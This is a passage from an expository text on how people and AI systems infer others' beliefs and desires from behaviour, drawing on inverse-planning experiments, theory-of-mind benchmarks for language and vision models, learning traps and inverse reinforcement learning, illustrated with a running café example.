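In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues made 78 animated scenarios by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They excluded five that no rational student would produce, leaving 73. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The table shows how well four models predicted the average ratings.

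| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True beliefs assumed | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Free movement assumed | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model in which people's beliefs are always true can't represent a student who hopes to find a truck that isn't there. The free-movement model allows for false beliefs but treats walking as effortless. If looking behind a building takes no effort, the student may as well look no matter what he expects to find, so his detour reveals little about his belief. An observer who forgot that Ana's walk takes effort would have the same problem.

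The motion heuristic, in the last row, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. It predicts each rating from cues such as whether the student moved towards a particular truck, without modelling his mind. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fell into two clumps, with little variation inside each, and that it did worst of all on desires. It also needed ten weights fitted to people's ratings. These are fair replies, but the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about what the student saw. The better evidence is that the full model predicted both the belief and the desire ratings.

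The high correlation for desires also comes from differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The layout of the buildings mattered more for beliefs, where the partial correlation was 0.28.

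Some paths revealed little about what the student wanted or believed. When he went straight to the Korean truck, both people and the model inferred that he liked it. Neither could clearly tell which of the other two trucks he preferred, or what he thought was behind the building, since he had never acted on that belief. Similarly, an observer who sees Ana stop for tea learns little about what she expects at the far café.

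The animation always showed the area the student could see, so the experiment tested how people reason from that information, not how well they work it out for themselves. Like the 2011 study, it measured the model's agreement with human judges, not its accuracy about real minds. Baker and colleagues suggest that people's judgements may well be accurate when someone is walking towards food, because people probably plan short walks efficiently. They add that people may apply the same reasoning in settings where others plan badly. The experiment did not test either suggestion.

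### Working out what someone saw

The same model can also infer what a person has seen when his tastes are known. In the second experiment, 176 people had to make this inference about the student. He liked an Afghani food cart best, then a Burmese one, then a Colombian one. The carts stood in the north, west and east spots in an unknown order, and the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. That makes 24 possible worlds, and the participants could not see which one was real.

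In one scenario, the student looks at the north cart, walks on until he can see the west one, then returns to the north and eats there. He left the north cart at first, so it wasn't an open Afghani cart. He later settled for it without checking the east, so he must have known that nothing better was available there. The only arrangement that fits has a closed Afghani cart in the west, the Burmese in the north and the Colombian in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

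Over 19 paths, the full model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91. It was 0.63 when the model assumed true beliefs and 0.46 when it assumed free movement. The motion heuristic, with 48 fitted weights, reached 0.61, so it no longer came close to the full model. This is stronger evidence that people consider what someone has seen, because they can't answer the question by noting which cart he walked towards.

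The success depended on knowing what he wanted. An observer who knows that Ana wants coffee and sees her turn back at the door can conclude that the café has none. If the observer knows neither what she wants nor what the board lists, they can conclude only that the board doesn't list what she wants.

### When looking is a choice

The student may have rounded the building to reach the Mexican truck, or just to find out which truck was there. The model has no separate goal of finding something out, though its planning can produce such behaviour. Baker and colleagues imagine the wall having a window that the student can look through but not climb through. In some cases, the model would predict that he goes to the window first, if it is closer.

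Looking can therefore be an action with a cost of its own, and people should be more willing to pay it when they are unsure. This gives the observer some evidence about strength. Take again the ordinary taste (a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.9) and the craving (15 and 0.6). Setting out for the far café is worth 8 in both cases. Now suppose Ana can look up the café's menu on her phone before she leaves, at a cost of 1, and have tea if it lists no coffee. With the ordinary taste, checking first is worth

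0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 7.5

and with the craving it is worth

0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 9

If she can check, set out at once or have tea, she checks with a probability of about 0.37 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Seeing her take out her phone therefore roughly doubles the odds that she has a craving and serious doubts. This is weak evidence, but the observer learns more from it than from any number of identical walks.

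### In view but not in mind

In the 2017 model, the student takes in everything in his line of sight. Real people sometimes walk past signs without reading them, misread them, or forget what they read. They also turn round for reasons unrelated to drinks. The table shows how some of these failures affect the evidence from Ana's behaviour at the door. People who overlook the board keep their earlier expectations, and people who misread it think it lists the other drink.

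| Assumption | If she turns back, ratio for the mistake hypothesis | If she goes in, ratio for the goal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the board correctly | 1,000 | 21 |
| One person in five overlooks it | 620 | 4 |
| One in twenty misreads it | 19 | 10 |
| One in fifty turns back for an unrelated reason | 46 | 21 |

Someone who turns back at the door has probably read the board, so the chance that she overlooked it only slightly weakens what an observer can infer from her turning back. Inferring her goal from her going in is much less reliable, because she may have missed the board and want coffee, not yet knowing that there is none. An observer who sees her go in should therefore wait to see what she does at the counter before concluding that she wants juice.

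Misreading the board is worse, because even a small chance of it removes most of the evidence. Someone who wants juice and thinks the board lists coffee turns back for the same reason as someone who wants coffee and reads the board correctly. An unrelated reason to leave, such as a forgotten wallet, has a similar effect, because the ratio of 1,000 depends on juice lovers almost never turning back. With a softmax planner of strength 1, they do so about once in 1,100 visits, and real people surely do so more often. The ratio still overcomes a prior of nine to one, but by much less than the simple calculation suggests.

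Forgetting matters when the evidence comes from something the person saw earlier. Suppose Ana passed the far café an hour ago, when its board already listed only juice, and now walks past the tea towards that café. If she is certain to remember the board, the likelihood ratio is still 148 to 1 in favour of juice. If one person in five forgets it and goes back to giving coffee a probability of 0.9, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1.

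People seem to assume that others remember what they saw earlier. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference*, showed 84 people animations of a figure that repeatedly chose one of two objects. In some animations the figure could see both objects. In others a barrier hid one of them from the start, or barriers dropped into place only after the figure had seen both. The figure then got a clear view of both objects and chose either the same one as before or the other. People found a switch less surprising if the figure had previously seen only one object, because choosing the only object in view is little evidence of a preference. If the figure had seen both before the barriers dropped, people were about as surprised by a switch as if it had seen both all along.

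Chen and colleagues' model infers preference, knowledge and perceptual access together. Its predictions of how much more surprising people would find a switch correlated with their ratings at 0.85, against 0.38 for a neural network trained on similar animations. The model also allows for knowledge that doesn't come from sight, since it starts by assuming a 50% chance that the figure knows about an object it hasn't seen. Someone watching Ana needs to allow for this too, because she might have phoned the café or heard from a friend that it keeps coffee behind the counter.

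What people hear is harder to interpret than what they see. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, give the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds nothing. Her remark explains what Kevin believed when he went to look. But if she knew that the magazine was on the table, her remark is also evidence that she wanted to mislead him. Unlike what a person reads on a menu board, what a person is told depends on the speaker's goal. To work out what Ana believes after talking to a friend, the observer may need to know what the friend wanted and how much Ana trusts the friend.

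### Machines that track who could perceive what

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later systems still use. The test has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, with written descriptions, and 600 questions with two possible answers each. Unlike the student with the food trucks, the simulated person has a goal and beliefs that the researchers know.

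In one kind of question, the person opens a container, looks inside and closes it without taking anything. The right conclusion is that they want something that isn't in it, just as Ana wants something that isn't on the board. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, got 4% of these questions right, where guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues suspect that it picked one of the objects in the container as the goal. When someone was about to open a container that didn't hold what they were looking for, the right answer was that they expected to find it there. GPT-4V gave that answer in 13% of cases. It got 94% right when the object was inside. Its answers seem to have been based on where things were instead of where the person thought they were.

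BIP-ALM, the system Jin and colleagues built, keeps a separate list of the facts the person could observe and updates the person's belief from that list alone. A language model then estimates how likely each action is, given a belief and a goal. This raised accuracy on questions about a closed container to 72%, compared with 83% for people.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests language models on a version of the food-truck problem. A person passes a Chinese restaurant, walks on until a Japanese one comes into view, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best. If it is open, the same path is consistent with having no strong preference. The paper's system, LAIP, uses a language model to estimate how likely each step would be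 under each of 20 hypotheses, given what the person can see from each room, and then applies Bayes' rule.

When the restaurant was closed, LAIP gave a probability of 48.4% that the person liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When it was open, LAIP gave that ranking 0.3%. The person's path was the same both times, so LAIP was responding to what the person saw. For the closed restaurant, GPT-4o, the language model LAIP uses, gave the ranking only 1.2% when asked directly. With two other prompting methods, the model's probability that the person preferred Chinese food rose, which is what one would conclude from the destination alone.

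Liao and colleagues record more explicitly what each person had access to. Their system, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate store for each person, and an event enters the store only if that person saw it, heard it or did it. Each entry records its source, so a remark counts as something the person heard and not as a fact. The system also distinguishes a cabinet that someone has found empty from one that they have never opened, because only the first is evidence about where an object is.

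They tested this on 50 stories in which someone sees an object in one place before it moves to another. They made four versions of each story by changing where the object goes and whether the person sees it move. When the person didn't see the move, PIP-ToM identified the person's belief correctly 99% of the time. Without the separate stores, it did so only 22% of the time, and all 78 wrong answers gave the object's actual location. PIP-ToM always located the object correctly with or without the stores, so the stores fixed a confusion between where the object was and where the person believed it was.

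The next table shows accuracy on MMToM-QA, as reported by Jin and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues. AutoToM is a 2025 system that builds its own inverse-planning model for each question.

| Who answered | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4V | 55.3% | 34.7% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 49.7% |
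| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% |

By 2026, a general-purpose model could answer the belief questions as well as people, but did no better than chance on the goal questions. The belief questions are easier partly because they supply the goal. A typical one asks what Elizabeth thinks is in the fridge if she has been trying to get a bottle of wine. In many of the goal questions, the system has to work out the person's belief from what they have seen and then use it to interpret what they do. These questions are closer to the problem with Ana, and PIP-ToM helps most with them. With GPT-4o, removing PIP-ToM's separate stores lowered its accuracy on goal questions from 90.3% to 76.0%, but on belief questions only from 99.7% to 97.7%.

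A system with no record of what a person could see has to infer their beliefs from other evidence. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, train a network to infer pedestrians' desires and beliefs from their paths. Its main clue to a false belief is that someone has stopped going to a place they used to visit, perhaps because they think it has closed. Someone might also stop going because they have tired of the place, but the simulated pedestrians' tastes never change. The network learns from the simulator's labels for each pedestrian's beliefs, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone could identify those beliefs.

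PIP-ToM's results also depend on its input, a written sequence of events that includes cues about who could see or hear each one. Liao and colleagues haven't tested how well it works when those cues are wrong. A robot or street camera would have to infer them from images.

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish two levels of this skill. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see a thing, which people do quickly by following the person's line of sight. Level 2 is judging how the thing looks from where that person stands, which takes more effort. An observer needs Level 1 to know whether Ana can see the menu board, and may need Level 2 to know whether she could misread it from an angle.

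Models that handle images have particular trouble working out what someone else sees. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with a toy monkey that looks at a card from the opposite side. In tests on 24 models, they recognised that the monkey sees something different 90.4% of the time, but worked out what it sees only 10.3% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. About three quarters of the errors across the study described the card as it appeared from the camera's side.

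Models can also have information about what a person can see and fail to use it. In the Director Task, a director asks a listener for an object but cannot see all the objects the listener can. A request for the largest block should mean the largest one the director can see. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which nine models made the right move 12.0% of the time on average. When the researchers first asked the models which blocks the director could see, the figure rose to 59.3%.

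*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Its 1,172 questions show a simulated home from the viewpoint of one character, who watches another move around it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 71.7%, when it kept written notes on what each character knew. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61.8% without notes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 50.5% with notes in the form of a graph.

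The scores for individual tasks suggest that the models infer a person's beliefs more easily from what the person does than from what the person has seen. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of questions right on a task that states what a character is looking for and asks what the character's search reveals about their beliefs. It got 61% on a task that asks what a character has seen and in what order. The other three models showed the same pattern. The tasks differ in format and scoring, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction matters for an observer of Ana. An observer who doesn't know her goal can infer her beliefs only from what she has seen, because inferring them from her actions requires knowing the goal.

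Yin and colleagues then replaced the videos with written records of where every object and character was at each moment. On a sample of 280 questions, this raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 61.1% to 87.1%. Its accuracy in judging which object someone could see rose from 75% to 95%, which suggests that most of its errors in those judgements came from misreading the images.

Accuracy on questions about how beliefs change rose only from 25% to 45%. In these questions, one character moves one of several identical objects while the other has only a partial view. The other character may see where the object ends up without knowing which object it was. In 14 of the questions, the right answer was that the character would be unsure, and the model gave that answer only five times. An observer who made the same mistake would conclude that Ana had a definite belief about the far café when she had only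 glimpsed its board.

In another comparison, two characters each had to fetch a different object without speaking to each other. When asked which cabinet the partner would go to, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly for each of two videos. But when asked only for a plan, it chose the same cabinet both times, and in one video the partner was going to that cabinet. Two videos are very little evidence, but the result resembles the one from the Director Task, where models often used another person's view only after being asked about it.

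## Repeated episodes and reactions to surprises

An observer who can't tell what Ana saw at the far café can watch what she does the next day. If she went there by mistake, the visit should have changed her mind about the café, but if she went for juice, she got what she wanted and has no reason to change.

Suppose the observer sees only which way Ana sets out each morning. Yesterday she walked past the tea to the far café, which had juice. On the mistake hypothesis, finding no coffee lowers her expectation of it from 0.9 to 0.2, so another walk is worth

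0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 − 1 = 1

against 4 for tea. With a softmax strength of 1, she chooses the near café with a probability of about 0.95. On the goal hypothesis the walk is still worth 8, and she chooses the near café with a probability of about 0.02. If she stops for tea, the likelihood ratio is about 53 in favour of the mistake hypothesis, which turns prior odds of nine to one for the goal hypothesis into odds of about six to one against it. If she walks on again, the ratio is about 21 in favour of the goal hypothesis.

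This calculation assumes that Ana found out there was no coffee, learned from it, and wants the same drink as yesterday. The observer doesn't need to know where she stood or what she could see.

### When the second morning misleads

Ana may have got no feedback, perhaps because she met a friend on the way and never reached the café. If that happens to one person in five, stopping for tea still favours the mistake hypothesis by a factor of about 43, but walking on favours the goal hypothesis by a factor of only about 4.

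Even with feedback, how much she should learn from one visit depends on the evidence behind her belief. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 is reasonable for someone who has only heard that the café serves coffee and thinks it rarely changes its menu. Someone who has been there ten times and found coffee nine times has good reason to treat yesterday as an exception. If she goes by her record, she now expects coffee with a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82. Walking on is worth 7.2 to her, and she stops for tea with a probability of only 0.04, so the ratio falls from 53 to about 2. The café would have to serve juice eight days in a row before she valued tea as much as walking on.

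People can also keep a belief despite evidence that should change it. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) point out that when an expected event fails to happen, people can easily blame the circumstances, which protects the belief from revision. Ana might decide that the coffee machine had broken down and set out the next day as confident as before, behaving exactly like someone who wants juice.

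Habit has a similar effect. Suppose one person in ten repeats yesterday's route without thinking about it. If Ana walks on, the ratio in favour of the goal hypothesis is about 7 instead of 21. More mornings can never raise it above 10, because one mistaken person in ten will make the same walk every time. An observer who ignored habit would multiply the ratio by 21 each morning and reach over 9,000 after three. Habit doesn't weaken the evidence from a switch, since people who act out of habit don't switch.

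Changing tastes weaken this evidence. If one juice drinker in twenty is tired of juice by the next morning, stopping for tea favours the mistake hypothesis by a factor of about 14 instead of 53. Ana may also have learned something the observer doesn't know, such as that the far café is closed for the day. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists routinely assume that people act on information the analyst can't see, which is why deliberate choices can look random to an observer.

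### Beliefs that keep people away from the evidence

Watching for longer can't help if Ana's mistaken belief stops her from discovering the mistake. Suppose she can reach the far café by a road or by a canal path that would save her effort worth 2. The path is perfectly safe, but she takes the road. She may think the path has a 0.3 chance of an accident, which would be worth −20 to her, making the path worth 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 less than the road. Or she may know the path is safe but enjoy the road enough to value it 6 more before counting the effort, which also leaves a difference of 4.

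Either way, she takes the road with probability 0.98. As long as she does, she never finds out that the path is safe, so the likelihood ratio is still 1 on the hundredth morning. With a softmax strength of 1, she takes the path by accident about once in 56 mornings, but one safe walk would hardly surprise someone who already expected to be safe seven times in ten.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general pattern the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat what has gone well become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. Denrell and March offer selective experience as an alternative to the usual explanation of such caution, which relies on traits such as risk aversion. An observer could therefore easily mistake the effects of early bad luck for a preference. They also found that learners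 take up more risky and new activities when they learn slowly or remember unreliably. For example, someone who forgets a bad first experience may try the same option again and have a good one.

This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The payoffs could be how much a customer enjoys each cup of coffee at a new café. She tries two cups, then has ten more if their average is above 0 and one more if it isn't. If the first two average 1, her overall average after ten more will be about 2/12, or 1/6. If they average −1, it will be about −2/3 after the one extra cup. Bad first impressions therefore last longer than good ones. Across many customers, the mean of these final averages is −0.14, and 59% of customers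 underrate the café.

A Bayesian learner gives less weight to a small sample, and Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average. But when payoffs and priors follow bell curves, more than half of these learners end up too pessimistic, while a smaller number are too optimistic by a larger amount. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* also finds that a substantial share of learners who use the best possible strategy become too pessimistic, and that very few become too optimistic. In its example, a man believes after some early failures that he can't sing, so he avoids singing and never learns that his voice is good. An observer who sees him keep quiet whenever others sing could reasonably conclude that he doesn't enjoy singing.

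These results affect the observer's prior. Even if people are right about cafés nine times in ten overall, they are probably right less often about the ones they avoid, because they get fewer chances to correct a bad impression.

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, tested whether people escape these traps when the world changes. They asked 214 people to approach or avoid cartoon bees. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point, and approaching a dangerous one lost three. A bee was dangerous if it had both of two features, such as two legs and single wings. Half the participants found out what a bee was like only if they approached it, and many of them settled on a simpler rule, such as avoiding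 every bee with two legs. That rule kept them from being stung, but they missed a third of the points they could have earned.

After 64 trials, the researchers changed which bees were dangerous without telling participants. For 21 people, the change affected only bees they were already avoiding under their simple rule. None of them noticed, and 19 kept the same rule for the remaining 96 trials. By contrast, 69% of those who had learned the full rule from the bees they approached noticed the change. In the half of the experiment where participants also saw what the avoided bees would have done, few settled on a simple rule, and over 60% eventually learned the new rule.

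We know that participants avoided harmless bees because of a false belief, since the researchers paid them for points. To an observer who didn't know about the payment, 160 trials of this would look like a dislike of bees with two legs. The comparison between the two halves suggests a test for Ana's case. If the road runs beside the canal and she sees people using the path safely every day, a false belief about the path should fade, so if she still takes the road after months of this, she more likely prefers it.

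Vanlooy and colleagues tested whether false beliefs last longer when people try to avoid losses than when they try to make gains. Their 601 participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after an uneven set of examples had made one bag look better. Each ball either won points or did nothing in one experiment, and either lost points or did nothing in the other. After 84 free draws, people who often won thought the favoured bag was 4 percentage points more likely to give the winning ball, which isn't reliably different from zero. People who seldom lost still thought the favoured bag was 7 percentage points more likely to give the harmless ball (p = 0.003).

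Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that avoiding losses helps to preserve false beliefs. Someone who is doing well with one bag has little reason to try the other. But the gap between 4 and 7 points is smaller than its standard error, so this comparison is weak evidence. The evidence is better within the loss experiment, where people who often lost had almost entirely corrected their belief (a difference of 1 point).

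### What exploring reveals

A learner can escape a trap by trying options that look worse. Q-learning, a standard method for machine learning by trial and error, is guaranteed to find the right values only if the machine keeps trying every action in every situation. Rawat and Rust point out that the machine must therefore keep taking actions that seem inferior. People also try options that look worse, which complicates the next-morning test.

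Suppose Ana wants coffee and gives it a 0.2 chance at the far café, but believes the café will have the same drinks on the next six mornings as it has today. Going back today is worth 3 less to her than having tea. If she finds coffee, she will be 5 better off on each of the next six mornings, which at a probability of 0.2 adds 6 to the value of going back. Going back once is therefore worth 3 more than settling for tea all week. If she is choosing between those two plans, she goes back with a probability of 0.95, almost the same as someone who wants juice. The earlier ratio of 21 in favour of the goal hypothesis only holds if she thinks about one morning at a time.

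An observer who suspects that Ana is exploring should wait for another morning. If she finds juice again, she has reason to return a third time when she wants juice, but not when she wants coffee.

Exploring also shows how uncertain she is. If she gave coffee a chance of only 0.05, she would expect to lose 4.5 today by going back and to gain 0.25 on each later morning, so going back would be worthwhile only if she had more than 18 mornings ahead of her. If she were certain there was no coffee, she would never go back.

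*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the time at which an agent stops looking to infer what it wants and how burdensome it finds looking. The agent might be testing a hypothesis, searching for an object or watching for a change. The method assumes that the agent weighs evidence by Bayes' rule and stops at the best moment. One early stop doesn't show whether a person is confident, finds looking tedious or cares little about the answer.

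A person's failure to check something is also informative. In a treasure-hunting game from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players needed an amulet that one of several wizards was carrying. They could watch another player who they knew had been fully informed of its location. If that player needed the amulet and walked straight past a wizard, the wizard didn't have it. Players watched for about three steps on a map where the other player's first turn revealed where the amulet was, and for seven on a map with two more wizards. Ana's failure to look up the menu doesn't support a similar conclusion about the far café, because she may feel sure and be wrong.

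### Surprise and disappointment

An observer who can see Ana's face when she learns that the café has juice may not need to watch her on a second morning, because surprise is evidence of what she expected and pleasure or disappointment is evidence of what she wanted.

| Reaction to finding juice | Ana expected | Ana wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised and disappointed | coffee | coffee |
| Unsurprised and pleased | juice | juice |
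| Surprised and pleased | coffee | juice |
| Unsurprised and disappointed | juice | coffee |

Her walk has already made the last two rows very unlikely, so the observer can learn a lot from either clue alone. If people look disappointed 70% of the time when they can't get the drink they want, and 10% of the time when they can, a disappointed look favours the mistake hypothesis by 7 to 1. This is much weaker evidence than a switch to tea, because people hide their feelings and frown for other reasons, such as the price.

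Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested how well people infer a character's beliefs and desires from her emotional reactions. Across four experiments, they varied whether she wanted, expected and caused an outcome. Participants consistently inferred her desires but had more difficulty with her beliefs. When she observed the outcome without causing it, their success in inferring her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react only to what happened or also to what she had expected to happen.

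When the character caused the outcome herself, participants also considered how probable her action was. If it was improbable given her beliefs and desires, they failed to infer her beliefs even after seeing both reactions. A Bayesian model that combined actions and emotional reactions had correlations of at least 0.95 with participants' judgements. This suggests watching Ana's face on the way to the café as well as at the door. Seeing her look eager as she arrives and crestfallen after she reads the board shows more about what she expected than seeing only the crestfallen look.

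Emotional reactions might even help with the confound of strength. Ana expects a value of 9 from the drink both with the ordinary taste for coffee (a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.9) and with the craving (15 and 0.6). If disappointment depends on the gap between the value she expected and the value she got, she should be equally disappointed in both cases when she gets juice, which is worth 0 to her. But she should be more surprised in the ordinary case, where she gave juice a probability of 0.1, than in the craving case, where she gave it 0.4. On a day when the café does have coffee, she should be much happier in the craving case, since she gets 6 more than she expected instead of 1. The observer would have to judge degrees of surprise and pleasure, which is harder than telling a smile from a frown.

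### Inferring preferences while someone is still learning

Some methods of inverse reinforcement learning treat the person as a learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can recover from a learner's actions when only the learner sees the rewards. Its example is a system that recommends films to someone who is still trying out genres before settling on thrillers.

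The paper first considers a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming the learner likes best whatever they chose most recently. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much the other options are worth, since a no-regret learner may be a planner who never makes mistakes.

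A softmax learner, who does slip, reveals more, provided that the learner's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. The paper's method estimates the reward of action a, up to a constant, as

R(a) = log p(a) / β

where p(a) is the share of past choices in which the person took a. The paper proves that the average error shrinks with time, but Ana's case shows how slow this can be. Suppose she takes ten mornings to learn that the far café has stopped serving coffee. She walks there with a probability of 0.98 on each of them and 0.05 on each later morning, when tea is worth 3 more to her than the walk. After 20 mornings, the method would typically rate the walk and the tea as about equal. It would put the difference at 2.3 after 200 mornings and at 2.9 after 2,000.

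The method is slow because it ignores the order of her choices. That order is the best evidence of a mistake, since a person with a steady taste would have spread her visits evenly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses the order. It assumes that at each step the learner adjusts its behaviour in the direction that most increases its reward, so an observer can infer the reward from the direction of the change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) works from states and actions alone, but assumes that the observer knows how fast the agent learns. That speed is hard to know for a person, and it matters because a coffee lover whose belief rests on ten earlier visits would learn slowly and look like a juice lover for a week.

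The guarantees in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also don't cover people in learning traps. If the canal path is better for Ana and she always avoids it, her average shortfall never shrinks, so she isn't a no-regret learner. She also isn't the softmax learner that the proofs assume, because that learner must eventually value every action correctly, including those it rarely takes. An observer who applied either result to her would conclude that she prefers the road.

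### Following beliefs as they change

Other recent methods try to track a belief as it changes. *AToM* (2025) does this for people who meet the same robot repeatedly and learn to move closer to it and more efficiently as they come to believe it will avoid a collision. The method predicts a person's movements from an estimate of what they believe about those around them, and corrects the estimate when the prediction is wrong. Someone who passes close to the robot once may be in a hurry, so passing steadily closer over many encounters is better evidence of growing trust.

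*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models drivers who repeatedly negotiate lane changes with a self-driving car. Each driver has a strategy that changes quickly and a belief about the car that changes slowly. The belief affects the driving only through the strategy, so a single manoeuvre is only indirect evidence of what the driver believes.

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) tested their method on records of real people deciding whether to flee wildfires. The records include what residents observed, what they did at each step, and how they rated six beliefs in a survey after the fire. One such belief might be that their home was in danger. The method learns to estimate these beliefs and predict actions from them, without seeing the ratings. Using the language model Qwen3-32B, it correctly predicted 92% of intermediate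 actions, such as seeking information or preparing to leave, compared with 38% for AutoToM. For most of the six beliefs, its estimates also matched residents' ratings better than the other methods' estimates did.

When Chen and colleagues removed the links between one moment and the next, the estimates of individual beliefs agreed with the ratings about as well as before. The links mainly improved the estimates of when beliefs changed and which ones rose and fell together. The ratings are an imperfect standard because residents gave them after they knew how the fire had turned out.

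Actions alone also couldn't show what each estimated belief meant. If "my home is in danger" were replaced with "my home is safe" throughout, and the rest of the model were adjusted to match, it would predict the same actions. Chen and colleagues use a language model's interpretation of the sentences to choose between the two meanings. The method also has no separate variable for what a resident wants. A resident who stays because she thinks the fire will miss her house and one who stays to defend it may act alike for hours, and the method can represent the difference between them only as a difference in belief.

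## Correcting a belief and watching what changes

If a resident stays home as a wildfire approaches and an observer doesn't know why, the observer could tell her that the fire is heading for her house. She should now leave if she stayed because she thought the fire would miss it, but she has no reason to change her plan if she stayed to defend it. Experimenters use the same idea when they change people's beliefs, keep their goals the same, and attribute any change in behaviour to the change in belief.

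### Telling Ana beforehand

The observer meets Ana before she sets out and tells her that the far café has only juice today. If she believes this completely, walking on is worth −1 to her on the mistake hypothesis and 9 on the goal hypothesis, against 4 for tea. She therefore chooses tea with a probability of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.993 on the mistake hypothesis

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁹) ≈ 0.007 on the goal hypothesis

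The likelihood ratio is again about 148, whichever she does. If she stops for tea, odds of nine to one in favor of the goal hypothesis become about 16 to one in favor of the mistake hypothesis. The observer doesn't need to know where she stood or whether she read the board, or to wait for a second morning.

Telling her is also a safer way to help than calling her back. If she wants coffee, she still ends up 5 better off, and if she wants juice, she walks on and loses only the time it took to listen. Even if there is only one chance in ten that she is mistaken, the information is worth 0.5 to her on average.

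The observer can't see what Ana would have done without the information, but in a crowd can compare people who heard it with people who didn't. Suppose 200 people set out for the far café, each expecting to find the drink they want, and the observer tells a random half of them about the juice. If 40 of those told stop for tea, compared with about two of the others, then about 40% of the crowd wanted coffee and were mistaken.

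The observer has to choose at random whom to tell, because people who ask about the menu may differ from those who don't. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) addresses this in an experiment on Covid-19 vaccines. Participants said which information they would like to read, then some received what they had chosen and others received information they had not chosen. The comparison can show how information affects people who would not have looked for it.

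Telling Ana that there is no coffee does not remove the confound of strength, but a less definite message can help. If she learns that the café has coffee on four days in ten, but not which days, the walk is worth 3 to her with the ordinary taste (a utility of 10) and 5 with the craving (a utility of 15). She then walks on with a probability of 0.27 with the ordinary taste and 0.73 with the craving. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favor of the craving if she walks on, and in favor of the ordinary taste if she doesn't.

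### Safe ground and slippery ground

Methods such as GeReL assume that people's mistaken beliefs about an environment affect the feedback they give a machine. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 participants.

The participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Shaheen and colleagues computed the best routes for stable and slippery ground, scoring each step as −1, the cookie as +10 and a fall as −100. On stable ground, Elfie could safely walk along the edge of a hole. On slippery ground, each step beside a hole carried a one in three chance of slipping towards it, an expected loss of about 33, so it was well worth taking a few extra steps to stay clear. Participants never saw Elfie carry out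 a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

Half the participants, chosen at random, planned on maps with grassy scenery and the rest on maps with icy scenery. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on a route away from them, and drew a route of their own. The experimenters then gave them more information. A random half of the participants read that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, while the rest read that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone rated the routes again, then gave three types of feedback in random order: choosing between two routes, correcting a route by dragging points on it, and placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan.

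To measure how cautious this feedback was, Shaheen and colleagues compared each participant's routes with the best routes for the two kinds of ground:

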